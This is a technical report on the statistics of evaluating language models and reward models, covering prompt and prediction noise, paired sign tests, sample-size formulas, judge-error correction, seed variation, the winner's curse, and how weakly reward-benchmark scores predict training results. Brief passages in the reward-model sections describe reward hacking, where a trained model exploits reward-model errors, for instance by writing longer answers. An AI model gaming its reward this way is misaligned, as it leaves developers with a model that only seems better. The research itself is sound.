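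Readers can do some of these checks from published tables. They can look up the older method's score in other papers that used the same model, data and benchmark, and see whether an add-on helps several competing methods by similar amounts or only the weakest. If the paper gives no search range for the older method, the reported gain may come from the new idea, from extra tuning, or from both. Testing on more prompts won't show which.

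## Calculating uncertainty and the number of comparisons needed

Even if researchers trained the competing method well, the reported gain may be due to chance, and it will look too large if they report only the best of many runs. Different prompts, another judge or another training run could have changed the result, so a margin of error that covers only the choice of prompts is too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing, who found that the standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small, which means that correct intervals would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

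### Noise from prompts and answers

A benchmark's prompts are a sample of all the prompts its designers could have used. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the error from this sampling data noise. Language models also give different answers when asked the same question again, which Wang calls prediction noise. The two variances add up:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

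Rerunning a model on the same prompts measures only the prediction noise. In Wang's example, model A always gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B always gets 52. B leads by 2 points however often we repeat the test. But a new set of 100 questions would typically move each score by about 5 points, so the lead is poor evidence that B is better.

Averaging several answers per prompt reduces prediction noise, and comparing models prompt by prompt reduces data noise. Without either technique, two models that score near 50% on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant. Either technique alone reduces this to about 8 points, and both together reduce it to between 2 and 4. Wang's data all come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the reductions may be different for win rates.

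One bad answer in RM-Bench can affect several of the nine comparisons made from the same prompt, so treating all 11,943 comparisons as independent would make the margin of error too small. A simple solution is the bootstrap, which draws many test sets at random from the real one, with replacement, and measures how much the score varies across them. If each draw takes whole prompts with all their comparisons, the margin of error accounts for the relationship between comparisons from the same prompt. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) instead adds a term for related questions to the standard error.

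### Paired analysis and the sign test

Suppose models A and B face the same opponent on the same prompts, with win rates p_A and p_B. An unpaired analysis ignores which prompts each model won, so the variance of the difference for one prompt is:

unpaired variance = p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)

A paired analysis uses the share of prompts that only A won, q_A, and the share that only B won, q_B:

paired variance = q_A + q_B − (q_A − q_B)²

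The sum q_A + q_B is the share of informative prompts. If the models tend to win on the same prompts, this share is small and the paired variance is lower than the unpaired variance.

The sign test treats each informative prompt as a fair coin toss if the models are equally good. In the 100-prompt example at the start of this report, the new version won 96 prompts and the old one 90. If there are 6 informative prompts and the new version wins all of them, the chance of that result is 1 in 64, or 1.6%. If there are 14 and the new version wins 10, the chance of a result at least that good is 9%. Only the first result is significant at the 5% level, although the headline win rates are the same in both cases.

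For larger samples, the sign test uses the number of informative prompts that each model won, W_A and W_B:

z = (W_A − W_B) / √(W_A + W_B)

A z above 1.645 is significant in a one-sided 5% test. Wang shows that a bootstrap over prompts gives almost the same answer.

### The sample-size formula

Let d be the true difference between two win rates and V the variance of the difference for one prompt. With n prompts, the standard error is √(V / n). A one-sided 5% test detects a gain when the measured difference is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.842 standard errors above that threshold:

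d = (1.645 + 0.842) × √(V / n)

Solving for n gives:

n = 6.18 × V / d²

The table applies this to an improvement of 0.2 log-odds, assuming equally difficult prompts and independent verdicts.

| | Evenly matched opponent | Opponent already beaten 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Win rates | 50.0% and 55.0% | 90.0% and 91.7% |
| Difference, d | 4.98 points | 1.66 points |
| Variance, V | 0.498 | 0.166 |
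| Prompts needed | about 1,240 | about 3,730 |

Smaller gains quickly become impractical to detect, because halving the difference quadruples the number of prompts needed. Confirming CPO's 0.55-point lead over DPO would take about 76,000 prompts with independent win-or-lose verdicts, and about 20,000 even if a paired analysis found that only 10% of prompts were informative. AlpacaEval 2 reduces the variance somewhat by using probabilities instead of win-or-lose verdicts, but its 805 prompts would still almost certainly be too few.

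Pairing doesn't change the numbers in the table, because independent verdicts on equally difficult prompts are uncorrelated. When difficulty varies, pairing reduces the number of prompts needed. Suppose the old model has a 10% chance of winning on half the prompts and a 90% chance on the other half, and the new model is 0.2 log-odds better on every prompt. The win rate rises by only 1.8 points. An unpaired test needs about 9,480 prompts to detect this, and a paired test needs about 3,430. That is a reduction of nearly two-thirds, but still almost three times as many prompts as the test would need if every prompt were evenly matched.

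A model that is 0.2 log-odds better wins 55% of the informative prompts, whatever the opponent or the difficulty, so researchers always need 617 informative prompts, the number in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' table. To find the total number of prompts needed, they can estimate the informative share in a small pilot and divide 617 by it. If half the prompts are informative, they need about 1,230 in total.

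### How judge errors compress a win rate

These calculations assume that the judge is always right. Suppose instead that it is right 80% of the time, whichever model's answer is better. If the tested model's true win rate is 70%, the judge counts 80% of its wins and 20% of its losses as wins, so the measured win rate is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%. Measured win rates would range from 20% for a model that always loses to 80% for one that always wins.

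In general, let θ be the true win rate, q₁ the judge's chance of recognising a win and q₀ its chance of recognising a loss:

expected measured win rate = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Measured differences between models equal the true differences multiplied by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0.6 here, so a true gain of 5 points is measured as 3. Detecting an improvement of 0.2 log-odds against an even opponent then takes about 3,450 prompts instead of 1,240.

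Judge errors can also inflate a win rate. If the judge correctly identifies 90% of wins but only 70% of losses, a model with a true win rate of 50% scores 60%. The problem is worse if the error rates differ between models, for instance because one writes the long answers the judge favours. The measured gain can then have the wrong sign, and adding prompts would narrow the confidence interval without removing the bias.

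### Correcting for judge errors

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It solves the formula above for the true win rate, with p as the measured one:

corrected win rate = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For a measured 62% and a judge that is right 80% of the time, this gives 0.42 / 0.6 = 70%.

To estimate q₀ and q₁, researchers need a calibration set, a sample of comparisons that people have judged as well. If it contains m₁ wins and m₀ losses according to the people, the variance of the corrected win rate is approximately:

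[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

With 805 test prompts and a calibration set of 100 wins and 100 losses, the 95% margin of error in our example is 11.4 points. The uncorrected score has a margin of only 3.4 points, but its interval is centred on the wrong value. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from the small calibration set. The paper's rule for choosing how many wins and losses to include gives 124 wins and 76 losses here, which reduces the margin slightly, to 10.9 points.

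Using the 200 human judgments alone would give a margin of 6.4 points. A judge model that recognises wins and losses equally well has to be right more than about 85% of the time for the correction to beat human judgments alone, even with unlimited test prompts. None of seven judges reached the required accuracy on Chatbot Arena data, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini reached it on AlpacaEval, where the comparisons were easier to judge.

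The paper tested the correction on human votes from Chatbot Arena for six older models, including GPT-4 and Vicuna-13B. In each of 100 trials, a random 10% of the votes served as the calibration set and the other 90% as the test set. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction brought the average error closer to zero for all six models. Its 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95 to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

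The correction didn't always improve the ranking. The table shows how often each method put all six models in the same order as the human votes.

| Judge | Share of votes used for calibration | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's uncorrected ranking was already good, so with a small calibration set the correction mostly added noise.

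The correction can change the order of models only if it uses separate error rates for each model. With the same error rates for all models, it multiplies every difference and its standard error by about the same factor, so it recovers the size of a gain without making it more statistically significant. To estimate separate error rates, a paper comparing a new method with DPO would need human judgments of both models' answers.

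The correction also assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on the test prompts as on the calibration set, which may be false if the answers differ in length or style. It treats human judgments as correct, even though people often disagree about which answer is better.

### Judge reliability on single prompts

Using several judges helps less than one might expect. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026), the majority verdict of 17 judge models disagreed with the human label on 34% of Chatbot Arena comparisons. If each judge were right 66% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 92% of the time, so the judges probably share many of their errors. Some of the disagreements may reflect human taste rather than errors by the judges.

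Agreement among judges doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. In one comparison, every judge chose the answer the human rejected. Ba and colleagues propose a risk score that can flag such cases without human labels. The score rises when the panel has no clear preference, when a judge's confidence differs from what the other judges' verdicts predict, and when swapping the answers or rewording the instructions changes the judges' probabilities. In the lower-risk half of the Chatbot Arena comparisons, the judges' majority verdict disagreed with the human label 19.5% of the time.

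The score is useful for deciding which verdicts people should check. But the calibration set should still be a random sample, because a set made up only of high-risk comparisons would overstate the judge's error rates.

Small changes to the judge's instructions matter as well. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, gave seven judge models the same rating tasks with the original instructions and with three altered versions, which had typos, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. They used an item response model to estimate the quality of each rated text, then checked two things:

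- **Prompt consistency:** how much the spread of estimated quality among texts with the same rating changes from one version of the instructions to another. They accept a variation of up to 10%.
- **Marginal reliability:** the share of the variation in estimated quality that reflects real differences between texts instead of estimation error. They require at least 0.7.

No judge met both standards on every criterion. GPT-4o met them for the relevance, consistency and fluency of summaries, but its prompt consistency for coherence was 29%. For the coherence of chatbot answers, none of the seven judges reached a reliability of 0.7. Choi and colleagues tested ratings given mostly by models from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not carry over to newer judges that compare two answers. Repeating part of a win-rate test with slightly different instructions would still be sensible.

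### Variation between training runs

A test over prompts can establish that two particular models differ, but a paper on a new method makes a claim about training recipes. Running the same recipe again with another random seed, which changes things like the order of the training data, produces a somewhat different model. If s_A and s_B are the standard deviations between runs of two methods, and each method has k runs, the variance of the measured gain is roughly:

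V/n + (s_A² + s_B²)/k

Adding prompts shrinks only the first term. In Li's experiment on school maths problems, the standard deviation over five runs was 2.27 points for plain DPO and 0.60 for ORPO. With one run of each method, the gain would have a standard error of at least 2.3 points, however many problems Li used. Five runs of each reduce this minimum to about 1.05 points.

Other experiments have found much less variation. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 points over three seeds, compared with a gain of 3.9 to 4.6 points over ordinary DPO. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compares two reinforcement learning methods on maths problems, using the same three seeds for both. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the new method beat the older one by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points. Seed variation is unlikely to explain gains this large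 and consistent, although the older method could have been poorly tuned.

Three seeds aren't enough when the results vary more. In a small DPO experiment in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), three paired seeds gave differences of 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. All three are positive, but the 95% interval for their average runs from −0.023 to 0.069. An exact test that flips the signs of the differences has only eight possible combinations with three seeds, so its one-sided p-value can't be lower than 1/8. Getting below 5% takes at least five seeds, for which the lowest possible p-value is 1/32.

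Researchers can't solve this problem by pooling the prompts from all the runs. They can learn a lot about one trained model from a thousand verdicts, but that model is still only one example of what the training method produces.

### Testing many variants

If researchers compare 19 variants with DPO and all 20 methods are equally good, testing each variant at the 5% level will produce about one false difference on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%.

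The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 19 comparisons, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.05 / 19, or about 0.0026. ORPO's lead over DPO in Li's experiment had a p-value of 0.013, which would have been significant in a single planned comparison but not as one of 19.

The correction works even when the tests aren't independent, as in Li's case, where every variant was compared with the same DPO runs. However, it makes real gains harder to detect: finding our improvement of 0.2 log-odds against an even opponent would take about 2,640 prompts instead of 1,240. Researchers can avoid much of this increase by naming one main comparison before they see the results. The number of comparisons should also include variants, benchmarks and judges that researchers tried but left out of the paper.

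### Why the best score is too high

Luck inflates the top score on a public leaderboard, just as it favours a method tuned over more settings. Suppose ten models all have a true win rate of 70%, and each answers 1,000 prompts. If their errors are independent, the highest score will average 72.2%, but the model that got it would average 70% on new prompts. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

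Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the size of this effect with a form of bootstrap. For AlpacaEval 2, they draw 412 of the 805 prompts at random, with replacement, 5,000 times. For each draw, they rank all the models and measure how far the winner's score exceeds its score on the full benchmark. They then average this excess over all the draws and scale it down to match the full number of prompts.

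The correction lowered the top AlpacaEval 2 score among 208 models by 0.54 points, from 77.83 to 77.29. That is about as large as CPO's lead over DPO, though a paper that compares only a few methods would have a different bias. Across 14 benchmarks, the corrections ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and on 12 of the benchmarks the leader was not clearly separated from the next model. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, the correction was 0.9 points, and 7 of the 13 increases in the record score in 2025 were smaller than that.

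To check the method, Xu and colleagues chose the winner on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored it on the other half. The average gap between the two scores was 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after. The correction can still leave some bias or overshoot when models have similar scores. It accounts only for chance in which prompts were selected, because it reuses the same saved answers and verdicts, and it can't account for unpublished runs.

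Researchers who have trained several versions can avoid the problem more directly by using prompts outside the reported test to choose the best one. To support a claim about the method, they should also repeat the training with new seeds, because the chosen run may have been lucky.

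## Checking whether a benchmark gain appears in use

Developers use reward models to get better answers, so even a real gain in a reward model's accuracy matters only if the answers improve. A higher benchmark score usually brings better results when the reward model is used for best-of-N sampling, but the link is much weaker when it is used in training.

### Choosing among 16 answers

Malik and colleagues ran a best-of-16 test of 113 reward models, using prompts from seven benchmarks covering maths, coding, factual knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and general chat. RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the average result. The factuality domain predicted results best, and the maths domain was especially informative about maths and coding.

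All the answers came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger models, but more of the 16 answers from those models were correct, which left the reward models less to choose between. Results on the different benchmarks then no longer agreed. The 0.87 therefore applies to a language model with plenty of room for improvement.

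### Training with 17 reward models

Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training, while a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3.

| Reward models | Runs | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, similar training prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
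| Same, but deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, different training prompts | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The last two columns average different tasks, so they can't be compared with each other.

The nine reward models in the first row differ by up to 18.7 points on the benchmark, but the models trained on their rewards with PPO differ by only 1.2. The best PPO result came from a reward model that scored 55.5 on the benchmark, the second-lowest of the nine.

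The Llama-based reward models have the highest benchmark scores and best-of-16 results, yet they barely improved the language model they were used to train. Malik and colleagues attribute this to a lineage mismatch, where the reward model and the language model come from different starting points. The mismatch can be as slight as the one between Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct, which share a base model and differ only in their later training.

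Two of the runs can be compared fairly directly because their reward models had the same training data, learning rate and number of passes. The Llama-based reward model scored higher on RewardBench 2 than the Tulu-based one (69.5 against 60.0), but the model trained with it had a lower average score (56.4 against 59.5). Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour answers from their own model family, which might explain the poor training results, but they didn't test this. They advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

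### Preference Proxy Evaluations

Doubts about RewardBench began with an earlier experiment in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024). The paper introduced a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), and checked it against full training runs and human votes.

PPE has two parts. The first is 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena on answers by 20 language models. The second has 2,555 prompts from five benchmarks with checkable answers, such as MATH and the coding test MBPP Plus. Each prompt comes with 32 answers from the same language model, some right and some wrong. This resembles training, where a reward model compares answers from one source.

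To find out which measurements predict useful training, Frick and colleagues chose nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores. Each reward model scored 16 answers by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the top-scoring answer was labeled as chosen and a randomly ranked answer as rejected. A separate copy of Llama was then trained with DPO on each reward model's pairs. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the nine resulting models and three Llama models without this training.

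The nine models' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, with margins of error of about 10 points. A gap of 44 Elo points means the best model would beat the worst about 56% of the time. Four of the nine rated slightly below the original Llama model's 1178, though the differences were within the margin of error.

RewardBench scores correlated negatively with these ratings. For example, InternLM2-20B scored higher on RewardBench than the 7-billion-parameter version (90.2 against 87.6), but the smaller model produced the higher-rated chatbot (1204 against 1173). PPE did better, with a correlation of 0.77, though with only nine models the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The 0.77 is probably also too high, because Frick and colleagues compared many metrics and subsets on the same nine models before reporting the best predictors.

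### How range restriction shrinks a correlation

A correlation depends on which models the researchers include. If they compare only top reward models, the scores vary less and the correlation shrinks, even if a better score helps as much as before. Statisticians call this range restriction. It is familiar in hiring, where an employer can compare test scores with job performance only for the applicants it hired.

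Let r be the correlation across all models and u the spread of scores (their standard deviation) among the selected models as a fraction of the original. The correlation among the selected models is then:

r_selected = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

This rearranges the Thorndike Case 2 formula. R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range* gives the formula for the reverse calculation, which recovers the full correlation from the restricted one.

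With a correlation of 0.87, benchmark scores account for 0.87² = 75.7% of the variance in results, and other factors account for 24.3%. If the standard deviation of the selected models' benchmark scores is only 30% of the original, the part due to benchmark scores falls to 0.3² × 75.7% = 6.8% of the original variance, while the 24.3% from other factors remains. Benchmark scores then account for 6.8 / 31.1 = 22% of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of √0.22 = 0.47.

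| Spread left after selection | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.47 |
| 10% | 0.17 |

The correlation approaches zero but never becomes negative, because selecting models by score doesn't change the direction of the relationship. A small sample can still give a negative value by chance. If the true correlation is 0.47, about one in nine samples of nine models would give a negative value. If it is 0.17, about one in three would.

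### How much of the breakdown range restriction explains

According to Gross and Fleischman's *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, the formula is correct when the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter along its length and selection depends only on the score. Le and Schmidt (2006) add that selection by score alone is rare in practice.

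The PPO runs by Malik and colleagues are a good test case because every score is published. Across the 12 Tulu-based reward models with similar training prompts, RewardBench 2 scores have a correlation of 0.88 with PPO results. Removing the three bad models reduces the spread of scores to 31% of the original. That narrower range alone would lower the correlation to about 0.50, but the actual value is −0.26, though nine models are too few to distinguish this from zero. The rest of the drop probably reflects the levelling-off, since the formula for range restriction assumes a straight-line relationship.

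Adding the five reward models with a different lineage or different training prompts gives a group of 14 that all score about 50 or more. Their scores have a correlation of −0.72 with PPO results, which is hard to attribute to chance, and +0.65 with best-of-16 results. The PPO correlation is negative because the mismatched reward models score near the top of the benchmark but give poor results in PPO. A correlation can become truly negative when something associated with high scores also harms training.

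Selection by other criteria can have the same effect. Frick and colleagues chose reward models partly for their popularity. If some reward models with modest scores became popular because they work well in training, choosing by popularity would pair modest scores with good results. Nobody has tested whether this happened. We can't tell how much of their negative correlation comes from range restriction, because they had no weaker reward models for comparison.

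Later experiments show that a wide range of scores doesn't guarantee a strong correlation. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) chose 13 reward models with a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores and used each to train four language models. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's improvement was below 0.4 and sometimes negative, whether they measured accuracy on the training prompts or on RewardBench 2. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results. These values are consistent with a sample of only six reward models, which would make them very uncertain.

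### Why accuracy is not enough for training

Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also uses their size. It makes answers that score above the average for their prompt more likely and those below it less likely, by an amount that depends on the distance from the average. Suppose a model tends to give three answers to a prompt, and two reward models score them. From the worst answer to the best, the first reward model gives 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. It orders all three pairs correctly, but its scores are all within 0.01 of the average, so they change the model little. The second gives 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8. It orders one pair incorrectly, but training on its scores makes the worst answer much less likely and the two better ones more likely.

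Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call the variance of these scores the reward variance. It depends on the language model as well as the reward model, because it covers only answers which that language model is likely to write. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to:

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

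If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time rises tenfold. The comparison makes sense only if the reward models use the same scale, since doubling every score would quadruple the variance.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models for Pythia 2.8B, a small language model. They varied the share of training pairs that were Pythia's own answers and took the rest from an existing dataset. They also made an artificial reward model that ranked all answers correctly but gave them similar scores. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, as a substitute for human preferences.

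| Share of pairs from Pythia | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Artificial | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The artificial reward model improved Pythia much more slowly than less accurate ones did. After one pass through the training prompts, Pythia's improvement, as measured by ArmoRM, correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's answers. The correlation was highest, at 0.94, with an average of variance and accuracy.

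These correlations depend heavily on the artificial case. Among the five ordinary reward models, reward variance and accuracy on Pythia's answers have a correlation above 0.99, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The five do show a practical problem with benchmarks, which typically use answers from other models, as this dataset does. Ranking the five by accuracy on the dataset's answers almost reverses their ranking by accuracy on Pythia's.

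High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several language models. The least accurate reward model had the highest variance every time, and training with it raised its own scores the most, but it didn't produce the greatest improvement according to ArmoRM. The best reward model also differed from one language model to another, so no single ranking of the reward models could have been right for all of them. Accuracy matters more in long training runs, because a language model eventually learns to exploit the reward model's errors, which is called reward hacking.

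Shang and colleagues, from the same research group, add that some errors do no harm. Suppose a model's own answers to a prompt score 5 on average, and the reward model scores a good answer 2 and a bad one 3. An accuracy benchmark counts this as a mistake, but training will make both answers less likely, so the model won't learn the bad one. If the bad answer had scored 6, training would have encouraged it. They therefore proposed a version of accuracy that ignores mistakes where every bad answer scores below the model's average. It usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlations with those results also stayed below 0.4.

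### Similar scores and opposite results

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing an answer. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2 split into pairs. Lai and colleagues then used each to train Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the quality of the model trained with RRM-32B collapsed, while the quality of the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving.

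One possible explanation is that a reward model can choose the right answer for a bad reason, for instance because the answer has bullet points. On one benchmark, the written reasoning for 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices didn't match a reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

Across all the reward models they used for training, Lai and colleagues found correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 between benchmark accuracy and the trained models' average performance. The weak correlation seems to come mostly from one collapsed run, which used RRM-32B. The six runs in their results table, which leaves out that model, give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81. Range restriction seems to matter less, although accuracy on one of the benchmarks ranged only from about 73% to 76%. The weak overall correlation still counts against the benchmarks, because a developer would especially want to avoid a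 reward model that leads to a collapsed run.

When Lai and colleagues counted a choice as correct only if the reward model's reasoning also matched the reference explanation, the correlations rose to between 0.92 and 0.96. This is promising, but it rests on very few runs and only one collapse. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote those explanations and judged the matches, so the measure may favour reward models that reason like Gemini.

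In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise reward scores by making the trained model's answers longer. Answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. The paper concludes that such weaknesses matter more for training than RewardBench scores do.

### Social bias in better-scoring reward models

A reward model can also improve on a benchmark without improving in ways the benchmark doesn't measure. Ghazaryan and Dönmez gave 24 reward models a choice between a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation of the same text. Models with higher RewardBench scores avoided stereotypes about race and religion more often, with correlations of 0.56 and 0.52. For gender, the correlation was −0.37, which was not quite statistically significant.

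The negative correlation comes largely from the 11 DPO-trained language models in the sample, which showed little gender bias either way, so it doesn't mean that improving a reward model makes it more sexist. Among the 13 dedicated reward models, the correlation was 0.18. More worryingly, dedicated reward models preferred gender stereotypes at every level of RewardBench performance. In a slightly larger set of 16 dedicated models, 12 did so significantly and none significantly preferred the opposite. The positive results for race and religion also need care, because they disappeared when Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared models within the same family.

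An overall bias score can hide biases within categories. One Skywork reward model was almost neutral overall, choosing the anti-stereotypical option about 49% of the time, but the rate was 36% for gender and 60% for religion. Ghazaryan and Dönmez didn't train any language models with these reward models, so it is unknown how much of the bias would carry over.

### A saturated benchmark as a minimum check

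An old benchmark that can't rank the best reward models can still catch bad ones. The PPO experiment included three deliberately bad reward models that Malik and colleagues had trained on flipped labels. These scored between 21.9 and 67.9 on the original RewardBench, while the nine good ones scored between 76.2 and 85.9. The worst of the three lowered the language model's average from 54.1 to 38.0, and its score on either version of RewardBench would have been a clear warning. Scores on the two versions correlate at 0.97 across all 17 reward models, so the older version works almost as well for catching bad ones.

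Malik and colleagues report that RewardBench 2 takes about 8 minutes to run on a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters, while a PPO run takes far longer. They describe a good accuracy score as necessary but not sufficient for strong training results.

Flipped labels are easy to detect, though, and a high score doesn't rule out subtler faults. RRM-32B and the Llama-based reward models would all have passed a benchmark check. A developer can use a benchmark to reject reward models that score far below the rest, then try the remaining ones in short training runs with the language model they intend to improve. A lead of a few points among the remaining models is a poor reason to choose one for training, but a better reason to choose one for best-of-N sampling.

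## Designing comparisons that stay informative as models improve

A team that tries out reward models or preference methods on its own language model has to design the comparison itself, including which models to compare, which prompts to use and when to replace them. A good design uses prompts on which the models could plausibly get different results, and it has to keep doing so after the models improve.

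### Deciding whether to use an outside opponent

Don-Yehiya and colleagues offer a decision tree that starts with whether one model is a natural opponent for all the others, as a DPO model is for several variants of DPO. If so, the judge should compare each variant with that model. The results then support conclusions about how each variant compares with DPO, but not about how the variants rank against each other. If two variants beat DPO on 56% and 58% of prompts, the second could still lose to the first in a direct comparison.

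If there is no natural opponent and there are at most three models, the judge can compare every pair, which takes no more verdicts than comparing each model with an outside opponent. With four or more models, the choice of comparisons depends on whether anyone needs a full ranking, and often nobody does. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a paper with a new method, an enhanced version of it and a cheaper version that uses a smaller model. The judge can compare the new method with a standard competitor, the enhanced version with the new method, and the cheaper version with either or both. The paper then reports a win rate for each pair compared, without overall scores.

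That leaves leaderboards as the main use for an outside opponent. Elsewhere, comparing two models directly takes far fewer verdicts. Detecting an improvement of 0.2 log-odds takes about 620 verdicts in a direct comparison without ties. Using an outside opponent requires two verdicts per prompt, and the total rises to about 2,500 if the opponent is evenly matched and about 7,500 if both models beat it 90% of the time.

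### Testing candidate opponents on a few prompts

For a leaderboard, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend using existing rankings to rule out the strongest and weakest candidates, then measuring the informative share of each remaining candidate on a small sample of prompts.

The shares estimated from ten prompts and between 3 and 22 tested models correlated with those from all 750 prompts at 0.87 to 0.97. With at least eight models, the correlation was 0.91 or more. The least informative opponents always ranked in the bottom three.

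These correlations make the pilot look better at finding the best opponent than it is. Two poor opponents, o3 and Llama 4 Maverick, account for nearly 60% of the variance in informative share among the 22 candidates, so a pilot that identifies them will produce a high correlation. Seventeen of the others have shares between 56% and 61%. Choosing an opponent at the top of that range instead of the bottom reduces the number of prompts needed by only 8%, so the choice among them hardly matters.

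A single pilot is probably also less accurate than it appears from the figures. To reach a correlation of 0.9, it would have to estimate each candidate's share to within about 2 points, which is implausible with ten prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the procedure 30 times, and averaging over the repeats would explain the high values. Thirty prompts would be safer when verdicts are easy to collect.

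Using several opponents also helps, but less than avoiding a bad one. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking from one randomly chosen opponent had an average correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.92 with the ranking from all comparisons, compared with 0.82 when o3 was the opponent. Adding more opponents to a randomly chosen one can therefore raise the average correlation by at most 0.08, while choosing o3 lowers it by 0.10. Maintainers should repeat the pilot when stronger models join the leaderboard, and publish the informative share beside the win rates.

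### Running a tournament for a full ranking

A leaderboard also doesn't need a fixed opponent. In a round-robin tournament, the judge compares every model with every other, and a Bradley-Terry model estimates each model's strength from the results. Xu and colleagues tested this on AlpacaEval's prompts with 20 models and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, then compared the resulting rankings with human votes from Chatbot Arena. Their correlations can be converted into the number of model pairs, out of 190, that each ranking orders differently from the human ranking.

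| | Without length control | With length control |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed opponent | 35 | 17 |
| Round-robin tournament | 30 | 13 |

The tournament corrected four or five pairs, while length control corrected 17 or 18. Part of that difference arises because Xu and colleagues' reference was a version of the Chatbot Arena ranking that already adjusts for style. Still, a maintainer with a fixed opponent and no length correction should add the correction first, since it requires no new verdicts.

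The main argument against round-robin tournaments is that they require many comparisons. Xu and colleagues therefore propose a design that needs fewer, modelled on the Swiss system in chess, which pairs players with similar results. A new model first plays a randomly chosen model from the ranking on all the prompts. The algorithm then updates the Bradley-Terry strengths and matches the new model with the one closest in strength that it hasn't yet played. It repeats these steps until the new model has played about log₂ M matches, where M is the number of models already ranked.

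| | Matches to rank 20 models | Matches to add a 21st |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed opponent | 19 | 1 |
| Swiss-style tournament | 65 | 5 |
| Round-robin tournament | 190 | 20 |

Each match covers 805 prompts, so the full round-robin takes about 153,000 comparisons and the Swiss-style version about 52,000. Xu and colleagues ran the judge four times per comparison, which multiplies both figures by four.

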